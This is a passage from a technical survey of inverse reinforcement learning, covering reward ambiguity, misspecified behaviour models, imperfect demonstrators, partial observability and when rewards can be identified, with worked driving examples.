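Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much a helper can lose by not knowing the reward. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. To see why, take the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and reverse its sign. The helper's losses under the two rewards add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half of it or more. A chauffeur who doesn't know whether the passenger wants the 20-minute or the 30-minute trip can do no better than toss a coin, which loses an average of five minutes out of a possible ten, whichever trip the passenger wants.

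Preferring simple explanations does not resolve this ambiguity, though it usually weakens results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. Any pair of reward and planner that fits the person's behaviour contains enough information to compute their policy. Given that policy, a few extra lines of code can produce the pair with zero reward and a planner that ignores it. This degenerate pair is therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. These two make the same predictions in every environment, so observing the person elsewhere would not distinguish them.

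Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They give qualitative arguments for this. One is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, so a reasonable account needs information beyond the behaviour itself.

One reply is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and some language makes the true pair the shortest. The paper acknowledges this, and its results assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The conjecture is also open to doubt, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a simplicity rule that can't separate a reward from its opposite is already insufficient.

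A stronger reply is that people judge what others want and when they make mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

Boltzmann rationality is an assumption of this kind. It fixes the planner, so MaxEnt IRL avoids the problem in the theorem. But any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so behaviour alone can't refute the assumption unless the modeller restricts the reward, for example to a function of a few features.

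### How wrong can the behaviour model be?

The standard models of behaviour are not exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found differences between human data and data generated from these models. They then ask which departures from a model are harmless. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data but assumes a different model from the one the person follows, and ask whether the learned reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strongly, ranks all policies in the same order.

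| Assumed model | Same optimal policies guaranteed | Same ranking of all policies guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Never, if the model is wrong | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational, with Q* | If the best actions are the most frequent in every state | If only the noise level is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | If only the noise level is wrong |

The second row is the action-based model that produced label bias, while maximum causal entropy uses the soft Q. The conditions for these two models also require every action to have a positive probability, though Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this requirement.

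The Boltzmann model with Q* allows any pattern of action probabilities as long as the best actions are the most probable. It therefore doesn't fit the motorway driver, who chooses the worse option most often.

MCE IRL can fail even when the best action is the most frequent. Suppose a ring road leads straight to the destination, while a town road leads to three equally good streets, each worth 0.5 more than the ring road. A driver who is Boltzmann-rational with Q* takes the town road on 62% of trips and then picks a street at random. Under the MCE model, 75% of trips would use the town road if all four routes were equally good, because three of them go through town. Fitting the model to the lower figure therefore makes the ring road better than each street by 0.60. The learned reward ranks the ring road first, although the driver usually took a better route.

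Another theorem shows that none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Suppose a driver with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses a reward of 1 now as often as a reward of 2 one step later. A learner who knows the immediate reward but assumes a factor of 0.9 infers that the later reward is only 1.11. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose this factor somewhat arbitrarily.

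These negative results rest on a strict standard, which requires exactly the same optimal policies for every possible reward. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. For example, if only a single transition earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. Skalse and Abate expected small errors in the discount factor or the transitions to lead to similar, though not identical, optimal policies, but left the question open.

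In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large the errors are. To compare two rewards, they remove the parts of each that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescale what remains to a standard length and take half the distance between the results. This gives a number between 0 and 1, which is 0 only when the two rewards rank all policies identically. They reject the Euclidean distance between the original rewards, which Hong and colleagues had used in an earlier analysis, because it can be large when two rewards express the same preferences, as with a reward and ten times that reward, and small when they express opposite ones, as with a tiny reward and its negative.

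With this measure, they give exact conditions for the error to stay below a chosen threshold, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. In the two-route case, for example, if a driver takes the first route on 51% of trips, the fitted reward favours that route by 0.04. If a slight disturbance lowers the share to 49%, the fitted reward favours the second route by the same amount. After rescaling, the distance between these two rewards is 1, the maximum.

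We can't tell from the log whether the driver's near-even split between routes reflects a weak preference or a high noise level. If the preference is weak, the driver loses almost nothing on the wrong route and the example matters little, but if the noise level is high, the driver may care a great deal about which route they take.

### Methods for imperfect demonstrators

One response is to give each demonstrator a separate noise level, so that more consistent people have more influence on the shared reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods by Beliaev and Pedarsani and their co-authors that estimate each demonstrator's expertise in this way.

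Estimating a separate noise level for each person helps when some people are merely noisier than others, but not when most of them share a mistake. Suppose four drivers all want short trips. Three wrongly believe the motorway is slow and take it on 10% of trips, while the fourth knows it is fast and takes it on 90%. With a common noise level, the model is fitted to an average of 30% motorway trips and assigns each extra minute a reward of +0.08. With separate noise levels, the maximum-likelihood fit treats the three mistaken drivers as reliable and the fourth as completely random, which strengthens the estimated preference for long trips.

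Other methods model the errors explicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. They also describe a more flexible method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. In the motorway example, a model could estimate the travel time the driver expects if the driver's other choices show how much a minute matters. These methods are consistent with the impossibility theorem because the list of possible biases or the rational starting point supplies the missing assumption.

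A third approach adds information about which demonstrations are better. T-REX, a 2019 method by Brown and colleagues, learns a reward from ranked trajectories. It models the probability that trajectory τ′ ranks above τ as

exp(r(τ′)) / (exp(r(τ)) + exp(r(τ′)))

where r(τ) is the total reward along τ. If trips of 50, 40 and 30 minutes appear in that order from worst to best, the learned reward can favour a 20-minute route that no one has driven. Ranking trips by the clock would also correct the mistake about the motorway, however many drivers share it.

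D-REX, a successor, produces its own rankings by cloning the demonstrator, adding noise to the clone's actions and ranking noisier trajectories lower. This is reasonable if the demonstrator does better than chance. The driver who avoids the motorway does worse. Fully random choices would cut the average trip from 29 minutes to 25, so the automatic ranking would be backwards.

Kim and colleagues point out that a ranking method also needs strict preferences between demonstrations, which may not exist if the demonstrators are equally good at different things. They construct an example in which the comparisons rank both good and mediocre demonstrations above a bad one but never rank good against mediocre. The example has more mediocre demonstrations than good ones, and T-REX gives all the reward to the mediocre action.

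Their own method uses a bound on how badly each person does. For each demonstrator k, with occupancy measure ρ_k, someone declares a number b_k. A reward r is feasible if

(best achievable average of r) − (average of r under ρ_k) ≤ b_k for every k

The rewards must be non-negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs, because otherwise shrinking a reward towards zero would satisfy any bound. Since the conditions are linear, a linear program can search the feasible set. The set still contains uninformative rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a much worse policy, such as a random one.

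If we measure each reward in minutes in the motorway example, the three mistaken drivers lose 9 minutes on average when short trips are good, and the fourth loses 1. If these losses are the bounds, a reward for long trips isn't feasible, because the fourth driver would lose 9 minutes under it, more than the 1 minute allowed. A hundred more mistaken drivers would not change this, whereas in a likelihood their data would outweigh the fourth driver's.

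The theory gives two ways to narrow the feasible rewards towards the right set. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their bounds are small, the truly optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every feasible reward. The same conclusion can hold without a near-optimal demonstrator if the demonstrators together cover enough of the task. Each badly wrong reward must then violate at least one demonstrator's constraint, which requires some of the bounds to be nearly exact.

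Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where a demonstrator who didn't know a portal ignored it. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best return under it, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | MaxEnt, 1 demonstrator | MaxEnt, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
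| Each knows one portal more than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more impressive because no demonstrator in it came close to optimal behaviour. But every demonstrator had the same noise level in the test's MaxEnt model, so MaxEnt couldn't give more weight to the better ones in the first row. The score is also incomplete, because a reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect 0. The rule for choosing among feasible rewards avoids that reward, but the score alone doesn't show that a policy trained on the learned reward would perform well.

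A second experiment fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators called one tool correctly and the other four incorrectly. The trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with at most one error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A model trained with MaxEnt averaged 32%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would achieve. Most demonstrators called any given tool incorrectly, and maximising the likelihood favoured the majority's calls.

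The method depends on the declared bounds, because a bound that is too small excludes the true reward and one that is too large rules out almost no rewards. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. In the motorway example, the observer would need to know that the fourth driver loses at most a minute per trip, but the four logs don't identify that driver.

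## What if part of the state is hidden?

The methods so far assume that the expert sees the whole state and that the observer's log records both the state and every action. Either assumption can fail. A driver may have to choose a road before finding out whether a bridge is open, or the driver may see everything while the observer's camera misses part of the trip.

Maximising entropy solves neither problem. Causal entropy stops the modelled driver from using information about the future, but still lets each action depend on the complete current state. If the real driver didn't know that state, the model assumes knowledge the driver lacked, and if missing steps distort the averages, the method matches the distorted values.

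### A sensible detour that looks like a dislike of bridges

Suppose a route over a bridge takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed, and the two are equally likely. A detour always takes 20 minutes. The driver has to choose without knowing whether the bridge is open. The bridge route averages 25 minutes, so a driver who cares only about time takes the detour.

An observer who knows the bridge was open, and assumes the driver knew too, sees someone choose a 20-minute trip over a 10-minute one. If the driver is optimal, they must dislike bridges enough to accept 10 extra minutes of driving to avoid one.

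Allowing for noisy choices doesn't help. Suppose the driver is Boltzmann-rational and each expected minute has a reward of −0.2. The driver then takes the detour on 73% of days, whether the bridge is open or closed. The observer fits one weight to minutes and another to using the bridge. Because the driver's choices don't vary with the state of the bridge, the exact fit gives minutes a weight of 0 and the bridge a weight of −1, which makes the driver seem indifferent to time and averse to using the bridge.

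### Replacing states with beliefs

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds signals to an MDP. The agent sees a signal z, which has probability O(z | s) in state s, instead of the state itself. The agent's belief b(s) is the probability of each state given everything seen and done so far. After an action a and a signal z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a)

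where the sum runs over the current states s. If a radio station reports the state of the bridge correctly 80% of the time, hearing that it is open raises the driver's belief from 0.5 to 0.8.

As Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, explain, the belief summarises the whole history, so we can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The soft Bellman equations become

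Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) θ · f(s, a) + Σ P(z | b, a) V(b′)

V(b) = log Σ exp(Q(b, a))

In the bridge example without a radio, the 73% share of detours requires −5θ_minutes − θ_bridge = 1. The true weights, −0.2 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and −1. Modeling the driver's beliefs therefore lets the true weights fit the data but doesn't rule out other weights. Data from days when the driver has different beliefs can rule them out. After a report that the bridge is open, the bridge route averages 16 minutes and the driver takes the detour 31% of the time. Only the true weights fit both the 73% and the 31%.

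Beliefs also explain why people spend time gathering information. An optimal driver averages 18 minutes with the radio and 20 without it, so waiting up to two minutes for the report is worthwhile. In a model where the driver already knows the state, the wait looks like wasted time.

The 2010 framework of Ziebart and colleagues covers this case by maximising the causal entropy of the actions given the signals. It requires perfect recall, meaning the driver must remember earlier observations at each decision unless they no longer matter. For example, a driver who hears the report at home must still remember it at the junction. The modeller can then average over the hidden variables, given the history, to get the probability of each next signal and the expected features. The usual backward and forward passes work on these histories.

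Ziebart and colleagues tested this on a simulated mechanic facing a car that won't start. The mechanic can test a component, which reveals whether it works, or replace it. Each action has a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration, so in principle the weights could distinguish an honest mechanic from a greedy one. The simulated mechanics followed an optimal policy with Gaussian noise added to the action values. Even with a tenth of the training data, the causal model predicted their actions better than a model based on past frequencies, and its error rate soon reached the minimum that the noise allowed. However, only the causal model was given the exact probabilities of every fault. The test also didn't measure whether the weights revealed the mechanic's motives.

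### What beliefs cost

With two actions and two signals, there are over a million possible histories after ten steps. Using beliefs instead of histories avoids this growth, but beliefs form a continuous space. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard, which makes an efficient general algorithm very unlikely. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) adopts a POMDP but learns from partial observations because full histories quickly become intractable.

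Choi and Kim extended Ng and Russell's margin approach to POMDPs. They assume the observer knows the transition probabilities, the signal probabilities and the expert's initial belief. The observer also needs either the expert's policy or a record of the expert's actions and the signals the expert received, from which the observer can reconstruct the expert's beliefs.

When the policy is available, it is a finite-state controller. Each node prescribes an action, and each signal leads to a next node. The reward must make this controller at least as good as every alternative, but a POMDP has infinitely many policies, whereas a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic ones. Choi and Kim therefore compare the expert with a limited set of alternatives, at beliefs the expert can reach. For a controller with 10 nodes, 3 actions and 5 signals, checking every one-step deviation means considering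 3 million policies. A method based on dynamic programming reduces this to 300,000 new nodes, and one based on the witness theorem reduces it to at most 500 if the expert uses every action. The resulting conditions are necessary for the expert to be optimal but don't guarantee it. A linear program then chooses the reward with the largest total margin, minus a penalty on its size.

Linear systems with Gaussian noise are much easier because the belief is always a bell curve whose width doesn't depend on the actions. A Kalman filter updates the curve's mean. If the reward is quadratic, soft value iteration has the same closed form as for the helicopter in the previous section, with the mean of the belief in place of the state. Chen and Ziebart later extended maximum causal entropy to these systems.

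For example, suppose a driver in fog steers to cancel the car's estimated distance from the centre of the lane. If the error in what the driver sees has the same variance as the car's real deviations, the best estimate is on average half the true deviation, so the driver corrects only half of it. An observer who assumes the driver can see clearly will conclude that the driver cares less about staying centred than they do.

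### When the expert's beliefs are unknown

The expert may also base its beliefs on a wrong model of the world, like the driver in the previous section who thought the motorway was slow. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) infer the expert's internal model and rewards together. They assume that an animal acts optimally according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong.

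The method first trains networks to approximate the best values and actions for many different combinations of rewards, dynamics and sensor noise. It then searches these combinations for the one that makes one animal's recorded actions most probable, without solving a new planning problem at each step of the search. An extended Kalman filter, which approximates a nonlinear system by a linear one at each time step, tracks the animal's beliefs.

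They tested this on a virtual task in which an agent has to stop near a briefly flashing "firefly". The agent has only noisy information about its own motion, so it becomes less certain of the target's position as it moves. In both a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional version, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents within the limits set by the amount of data. The simulated agents belonged to the family of models that the method searches, but a real animal may not.

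As in the motorway example, the same choices fit different pairs of reward and belief. A driver who always takes the detour may care only about time and think the bridge is less than two-thirds likely to be open, or may think it is 80% likely to be open but have a dislike of bridges equivalent to more than 4 minutes of travel time. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring both reward and belief is ill-posed in general, and rely on a sufficiently constrained model.

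When the observer can't see the animal's signals, the method also takes a shortcut by assuming the most probable signal for each true state instead of averaging over all possible signals. In the radio example, this treats every report as correct, when a fifth of them were wrong. With a long log, the fitted weight on minutes would be −0.10, half the true value, and the driver would appear to dislike bridges slightly. Averaging over both possible reports would give the correct weights. The shortcut does little harm if the sensors are accurate.

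*Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* addresses a different problem, in which the expert knows the true model of the environment and the learner doesn't. The learner can then use the expert's choices as evidence about the environment, which is useful in settings that are hard to model explicitly, such as dialogue systems.

### Filling in what the observer missed

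Suppose the expert sees the whole state but the observer's record has gaps. A 2014 method by Bogert and Doshi computed feature averages only over the states the observer could see, as Osa and colleagues describe. But if a feature occurs only in hidden states, the gradient for its weight is always zero, so the method never learns that weight.

Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, instead average over what the expert might have done in the gaps. Split a trajectory τ into a visible part y and a hidden part h. In a deterministic environment, the log-likelihood of the visible part is

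log P(y) = log Σ exp(θ · f(y, h)) − log Z(θ)

where the sum runs over every h that could complete y. Its gradient is

Σ P(h | y) f(y, h) − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

This is the usual gradient, except that an average over possible completions replaces the expert's feature counts. The average depends on θ, so expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two:

1. Choose starting weights θ.
2. Under the current θ, compute the probability of each way to complete each recorded trip, and average the features accordingly.
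3. Treat these averages as f̃ and refit θ with ordinary MaxEnt IRL.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until θ stops changing.

To see why this never lowers the likelihood, let θ_k be the weights before a refit. For any θ,

log P(y; θ) = Σ P(h | y; θ_k) log P(y, h; θ) − Σ P(h | y; θ_k) log P(h | y; θ)

Step 3 maximises the first sum, averaged over the log. Moving from θ_k to θ also increases the rest of the expression by KL(P(h | y; θ_k)∥P(h | y; θ)), which can't be negative.

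In the earlier toll-road network, a driver takes either a free road or a toll bridge, and after the bridge either a free street or a toll tunnel. Suppose a camera shows that the driver crossed the bridge on eight trips out of ten, but the observer can't see which route the driver took after it. Under the model with θ = 0, half of those eight trips are expected to use the tunnel, so the average is 1.2 tolls per trip, and refitting gives θ = 0.305. The higher θ makes the tunnel more likely, which raises the average, and further rounds give 0.40, 0.43 and 0.44, converging to 0.446. If the observer counted the unseen tolls as zero, the average would be 0.8 and θ would have the wrong sign, at −0.305.

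EM succeeds here because both tolls share a weight, so the visible choice is evidence about the hidden one. With separate weights, the log would determine only that exp(θ_bridge) × (1 + exp(θ_tunnel)) = 4, and EM's answer would depend on the starting weights. Even when one answer is best, the likelihood may have several local maxima, so Bogert and colleagues restart the algorithm from different weights and keep the solution with the highest entropy.

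One of the two tests was a simulation in which a drone watched a fugitive cross a 3-by-4 grid. Forest hid some of the sectors, and the test varied how much of the grid was visible. The fugitive moved as intended 90% of the time. The reward had three features: a penalty for moving, a safe sector and a penalty sector.

In the second test, people sorted 24 balls of four types into two bins while an eight-camera motion-capture system and a video camera recorded them. Some balls were soft clay and needed a gentle grip, but no sensor measured force. Gentle grabs take longer on average, so the duration of each action gave a clue to the grip. A robot arm learned from these recordings to sort the balls and handle the soft type gently. This is a favourable case for EM because the modellers already knew that grip mattered and had included it as a hidden part of the action.

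The amount of computation rises quickly with the length of the gap. If a robot has four actions, ten hidden steps allow about a million action sequences, and each round of EM also requires a full IRL fit. Bogert and Doshi's *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* treats a harder case, where robots block one another from view or leave the sensor's range. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) updates the estimate as new demonstrations arrive instead of starting over, and gives a probabilistic bound on the error even when the view is partial.

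The hidden variable can also be the expert's current goal. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) gives each goal its own reward, lets the goal change during a trajectory, and uses EM to infer the current goal. The step that estimates the rewards has a closed-form least-squares solution, but it requires known transition probabilities.

### Noisy records

A record can be complete but contain errors. Suppose a driver takes the better of two routes on 90% of trips, but a camera records the wrong route 20% of the time. The better route therefore appears in 74% of the logged trips. Treating the camera's errors as the driver's choices lowers the estimated difference in reward from 2.20 to 1.05.

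If the observer knows the camera's error rate, EM can correct this by weighting each possible trajectory according to how likely it is to have produced the recorded signals. If the observer doesn't know the error rate, they can't rule out that the same log came from a perfectly consistent driver and a camera that is wrong 26% of the time.

Kitani and colleagues used a model of this kind in 2012 to forecast people's movements from noisy images, but it doesn't compute a policy for a robot to follow. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) classifies it as a hidden-variable MDP, a special case of a POMDP. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends MCE IRL to noisy observations and also uses EM. *Marginal MAP estimation for inverse RL under occlusion with observer noise*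 (2022) criticises EM as slow and prone to local optima, and looks for the most probable reward after summing over the hidden data.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

A learner may be unable to imitate even a perfect log if the expert could see something the learner can't. Suppose the expert can see whether the bridge is open and averages 15 minutes per trip, while a learner who can't see this averages at least 20 minutes under any policy. Because the learner can't match the expert's average, the fitted weight grows without limit, as in the mountain-pass example.

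Djeumou and colleagues call this information asymmetry. They apply maximum causal entropy to a learner in a POMDP and add a rule in temporal logic, such as "avoid the traps with a probability of at least 90%". The learner's policy depends on the current signal and a limited memory, so it lacks perfect recall and the optimisation is no longer convex. To see why, consider a policy σ with no memory. The frequency of action a in state s is

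μ(s) × Σ O(z | s) σ(a | z)

where μ(s) is how often the learner visits s. Both μ and σ are unknown, so the constraint contains their product. The algorithm repeatedly solves a linear approximation around the last policy, limits how far the policy can move, and rejects any step that doesn't improve the real objective. It finds a locally optimal policy.

In a small maze, the learner could see only the walls around it. A learner without memory or a rule had a 57% lower return when its expert had seen the whole maze than when the expert also had a partial view. Ten memory states reduced this gap to 18%, and adding the rule almost eliminated it. Used as a planner, the algorithm also handled a problem with 36,361 states, for which SARSOP, a standard belief-based solver, found no policy within an hour. On the maze, SARSOP was faster and found a slightly better policy.

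Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, tried the method on a simulated ground vehicle with ten demonstrations. The vehicle could observe only four cells in each direction and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. The human drivers often crossed gravel, which the reference reward penalised heavily. The learned policy avoided gravel only when it had a rule against driving on it. Because the rule supplied a preference that the demonstrations didn't show, the result is better evidence for the value of rules than for recovering rewards from data. The method also requires known transition and signal probabilities.

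Sometimes we don't know what the expert saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who use treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and B for everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and the records omit blood pressure, IRL makes B look like the better treatment and makes the doctors look wrong a quarter of the time.

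The method measures how much missing information would make the experts' choices look optimal. It first fits a shared reward with a version of MCE IRL. It then freezes this reward and adds a correction for each patient, with a penalty on the size of the correction. Each correction is constant throughout the patient's stay.

In simulated navigation tasks, the average correction was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined a single turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the average correction was 13.66 when the model used only the time, 13.56 after adding variables that predict little, and 5.63 with all recorded variables. With all the variables, the model matched 63% of clinicians' actions without the corrections and 89% with them. Some increase is inevitable, because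 the corrections are fitted to the same actions used to measure the match. A clinician who chose treatments at random would need corrections too, so their size indicates missing information only if the clinicians' decisions were close to optimal, as Benac and colleagues assume.

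## Does the method recover the true reward?

Suppose the expert is soft-optimal and the observer sees every state and action in a log long enough to determine the exact policy, so the problems of the last two sections don't arise. Maximising entropy then selects a single, correct distribution over behaviour. It still doesn't identify the true reward, because many rewards have the same soft-optimal policy.

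### Every reward that fits a policy

GenPQR relies on a formula for the rewards that fit a policy. With an entropy weight of 1, rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The expert's true reward therefore has this form, with V as the expert's soft value function. Cao and colleagues proved that, conversely, any function V gives a reward that fits if every action has a positive probability.

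To see why, pick a V and define r by the formula. Then r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] equals log π(a | s) + V(s). Summing the exponential of this over the actions gives exp(V(s)), because the probabilities add up to one. So V solves the soft Bellman equations for r. With discounting, these equations have only one solution, so V is the value function for r, and the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q − V) = π.

With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values V(s). One of these doesn't matter, because raising V by the same amount in every state only adds a constant to the reward.

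Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)], where Φ is the difference between their value functions. Apart from the sign of Φ, this difference is the potential-based reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel and leave only Φ(s0), as in the proof for Trust Region IRL.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, but their shaping term depends on the next state that actually occurs. A learned reward r(s, a) instead contains an average over next states, computed with the old transition probabilities. If the transitions change, that average is no longer correct, and the ambiguity in the reward can affect which policies are optimal.

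### Two rewards and a closed bridge

Suppose a driver is either north or south of a river and each day either stays or crosses. The driver crosses half the time from either side, and the discount factor is 0.5. Setting V to 2 log 2 on both sides gives the first reward below. Raising V(south) by 2 gives the second.

| Choice | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| North, stay | 0 | 0 |
| North, cross | 0 | −1 |
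| South, stay | 0 | 1 |
| South, cross | 0 | 2 |

The first driver is indifferent to everything. The second gains 1 for each day that begins in the south, pays a deposit of 1 to cross south and gets it back when crossing north again. On the north side, the deposit exactly offsets the discounted value of being in the south, so the second driver, like the first, crosses half the time.

Now the police close the bridge just beyond the toll booth. Anyone who tries to cross from the north still pays but stays in the north. The first reward predicts that the driver will try on 50% of days, and the second predicts 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Lowering V(south) by 2 instead would give 73%, and other choices of V can give any percentage between 0 and 100. If the second driver paid the deposit only on arriving in the south, the prediction would still be 50%, because the shaping term would change along with the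 transitions.

### Measuring choices against a baseline

When a model keeps behaviour close to a baseline policy π0, the same rearrangement gives

r(s, a) = log(π(a | s)/π0(a | s)) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

We can still choose V as freely as before, and the reward now also depends on π0. Suppose the baseline crosses on 20% of days. With V = 0, the reward is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for crossing and log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for staying. The driver who looked indifferent now seems to like crossing, just as changing the baseline reversed the sign of the weight on toll roads.

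If the baseline stays in the model, this reward still predicts 50% after the closure. An engineer who discards the baseline and keeps the reward will predict 80%. Keeping the baseline also assumes that it still holds after the closure, but the drivers it describes may have settled on 20% because of where the bridge used to lead.

### Watching the expert in two environments

The formula mixes today's reward with the value of tomorrow's state. Observing the same reward under different transitions or discount factors can separate them. Let expert 1 and expert 2 share a reward and have policies π1 and π2. Setting their two formulas for r equal gives

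V1(s) − γ1 E1[V1(s′)] − V2(s) + γ2 E2[V2(s′)] = log π2(a | s) − log π1(a | s)

where E1 and E2 average over each expert's transitions. There is one linear equation for each state and action, and the 2n values of V1 and V2 are unknown. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is identified up to a constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that when zero replaces the right-hand side, every solution has a constant V1 or a constant V2.

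Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an equivalent condition that is easy to check. For each action a, let T1,a and T2,a be the transition matrices in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Each action gives a block with I − γ1 T1,a on the left and I − γ2 T2,a on the right. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix formed by stacking these blocks has rank 2n − 1. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains failure in terms of shaping. Identification is impossible if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can make the shaped rewards identical.

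Watching the driver before and after the closure meets the condition. If Φ1 and Φ2 are changes to V1 and V2 that leave every equation satisfied, then by the equations for staying, Φ1 and Φ2 must be equal on each side of the river. The equation for crossing from the north then becomes Φ1(north) − ½Φ1(south) = ½Φ1(north), so Φ1 is the same on both sides and the reward is fixed up to a constant.

A different discount factor can also be enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second driver would cross on 69% of days from the north and 31% from the south, while the first would still cross on half. When only the discount factor differs, Rolland and colleagues' condition is that a function w of the state must be constant if, in each state, E[w(s′)] is the same for every action.

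In their tests, all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions met the rank condition. Two grid worlds that differed only in how often moves failed to go as intended also met it.

In practice, the harder requirement to meet is that the experts share a reward, because two drivers in different cities may want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert whose environment changes over time, which needs only the weaker assumption that the expert's preferences stay the same. If both experts also share a baseline, it cancels from the right-hand side of the equation above, so even comparing the two experts can't show which baseline is correct.

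### When identification is impossible but transfer works

The expert's actions don't affect some state variables, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the state includes such a variable. For instance, a bonus for sunny days would not change the expert's decisions in any of the environments.

That bonus is also irrelevant to predictions, as long as nobody can control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the less demanding question of when every reward that fits the observed experts gives the right policy in a new environment. Their answer is another rank condition, which holds exactly when observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow the possible rewards.

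They tested this on a 400-state grid with random wind. They could not identify the reward from four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind directions, but the reward they recovered produced the correct policy under an unseen distribution. A fifth expert would have added nothing. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

### Restricting the possible rewards

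An observer who sees only one expert has to narrow the class of rewards instead. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. show that if the reward depends only on the state, the condition for recovering it is the same as with two discount factors. In the river example, only the first reward satisfies this assumption.

The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can be partly tested. If the driver crossed on 60% of days from either side, no state-only reward would fit, because the choices in the north would imply that the south is the better place to be, and the choices in the south would imply the opposite.

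With deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues restate the condition as a property of the map. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The condition requires chains of links to connect all the states. It fails for a commuter who spends every night at home and every day at one of two offices, because no state can lead to either home or an office in one step. Adding c to the reward at home and subtracting c/γ at both offices doesn't change any of the commuter's choices, so we can't tell from the log whether the commuter prefers nights or days.

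Linear features can make the reward identifiable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the weights θ are identified exactly when the Hessian of the loss, its matrix of second derivatives, is positive in every direction. Equivalently, no nonzero combination of the features is a pure shaping term on the states and actions that occur. In the river example, one feature could count days that begin in the south and another the deposits paid and returned. Each feature's weight is identifiable if it is the only feature, but the two weights aren't identifiable together because the features sum to the second reward in the table, which is pure shaping.

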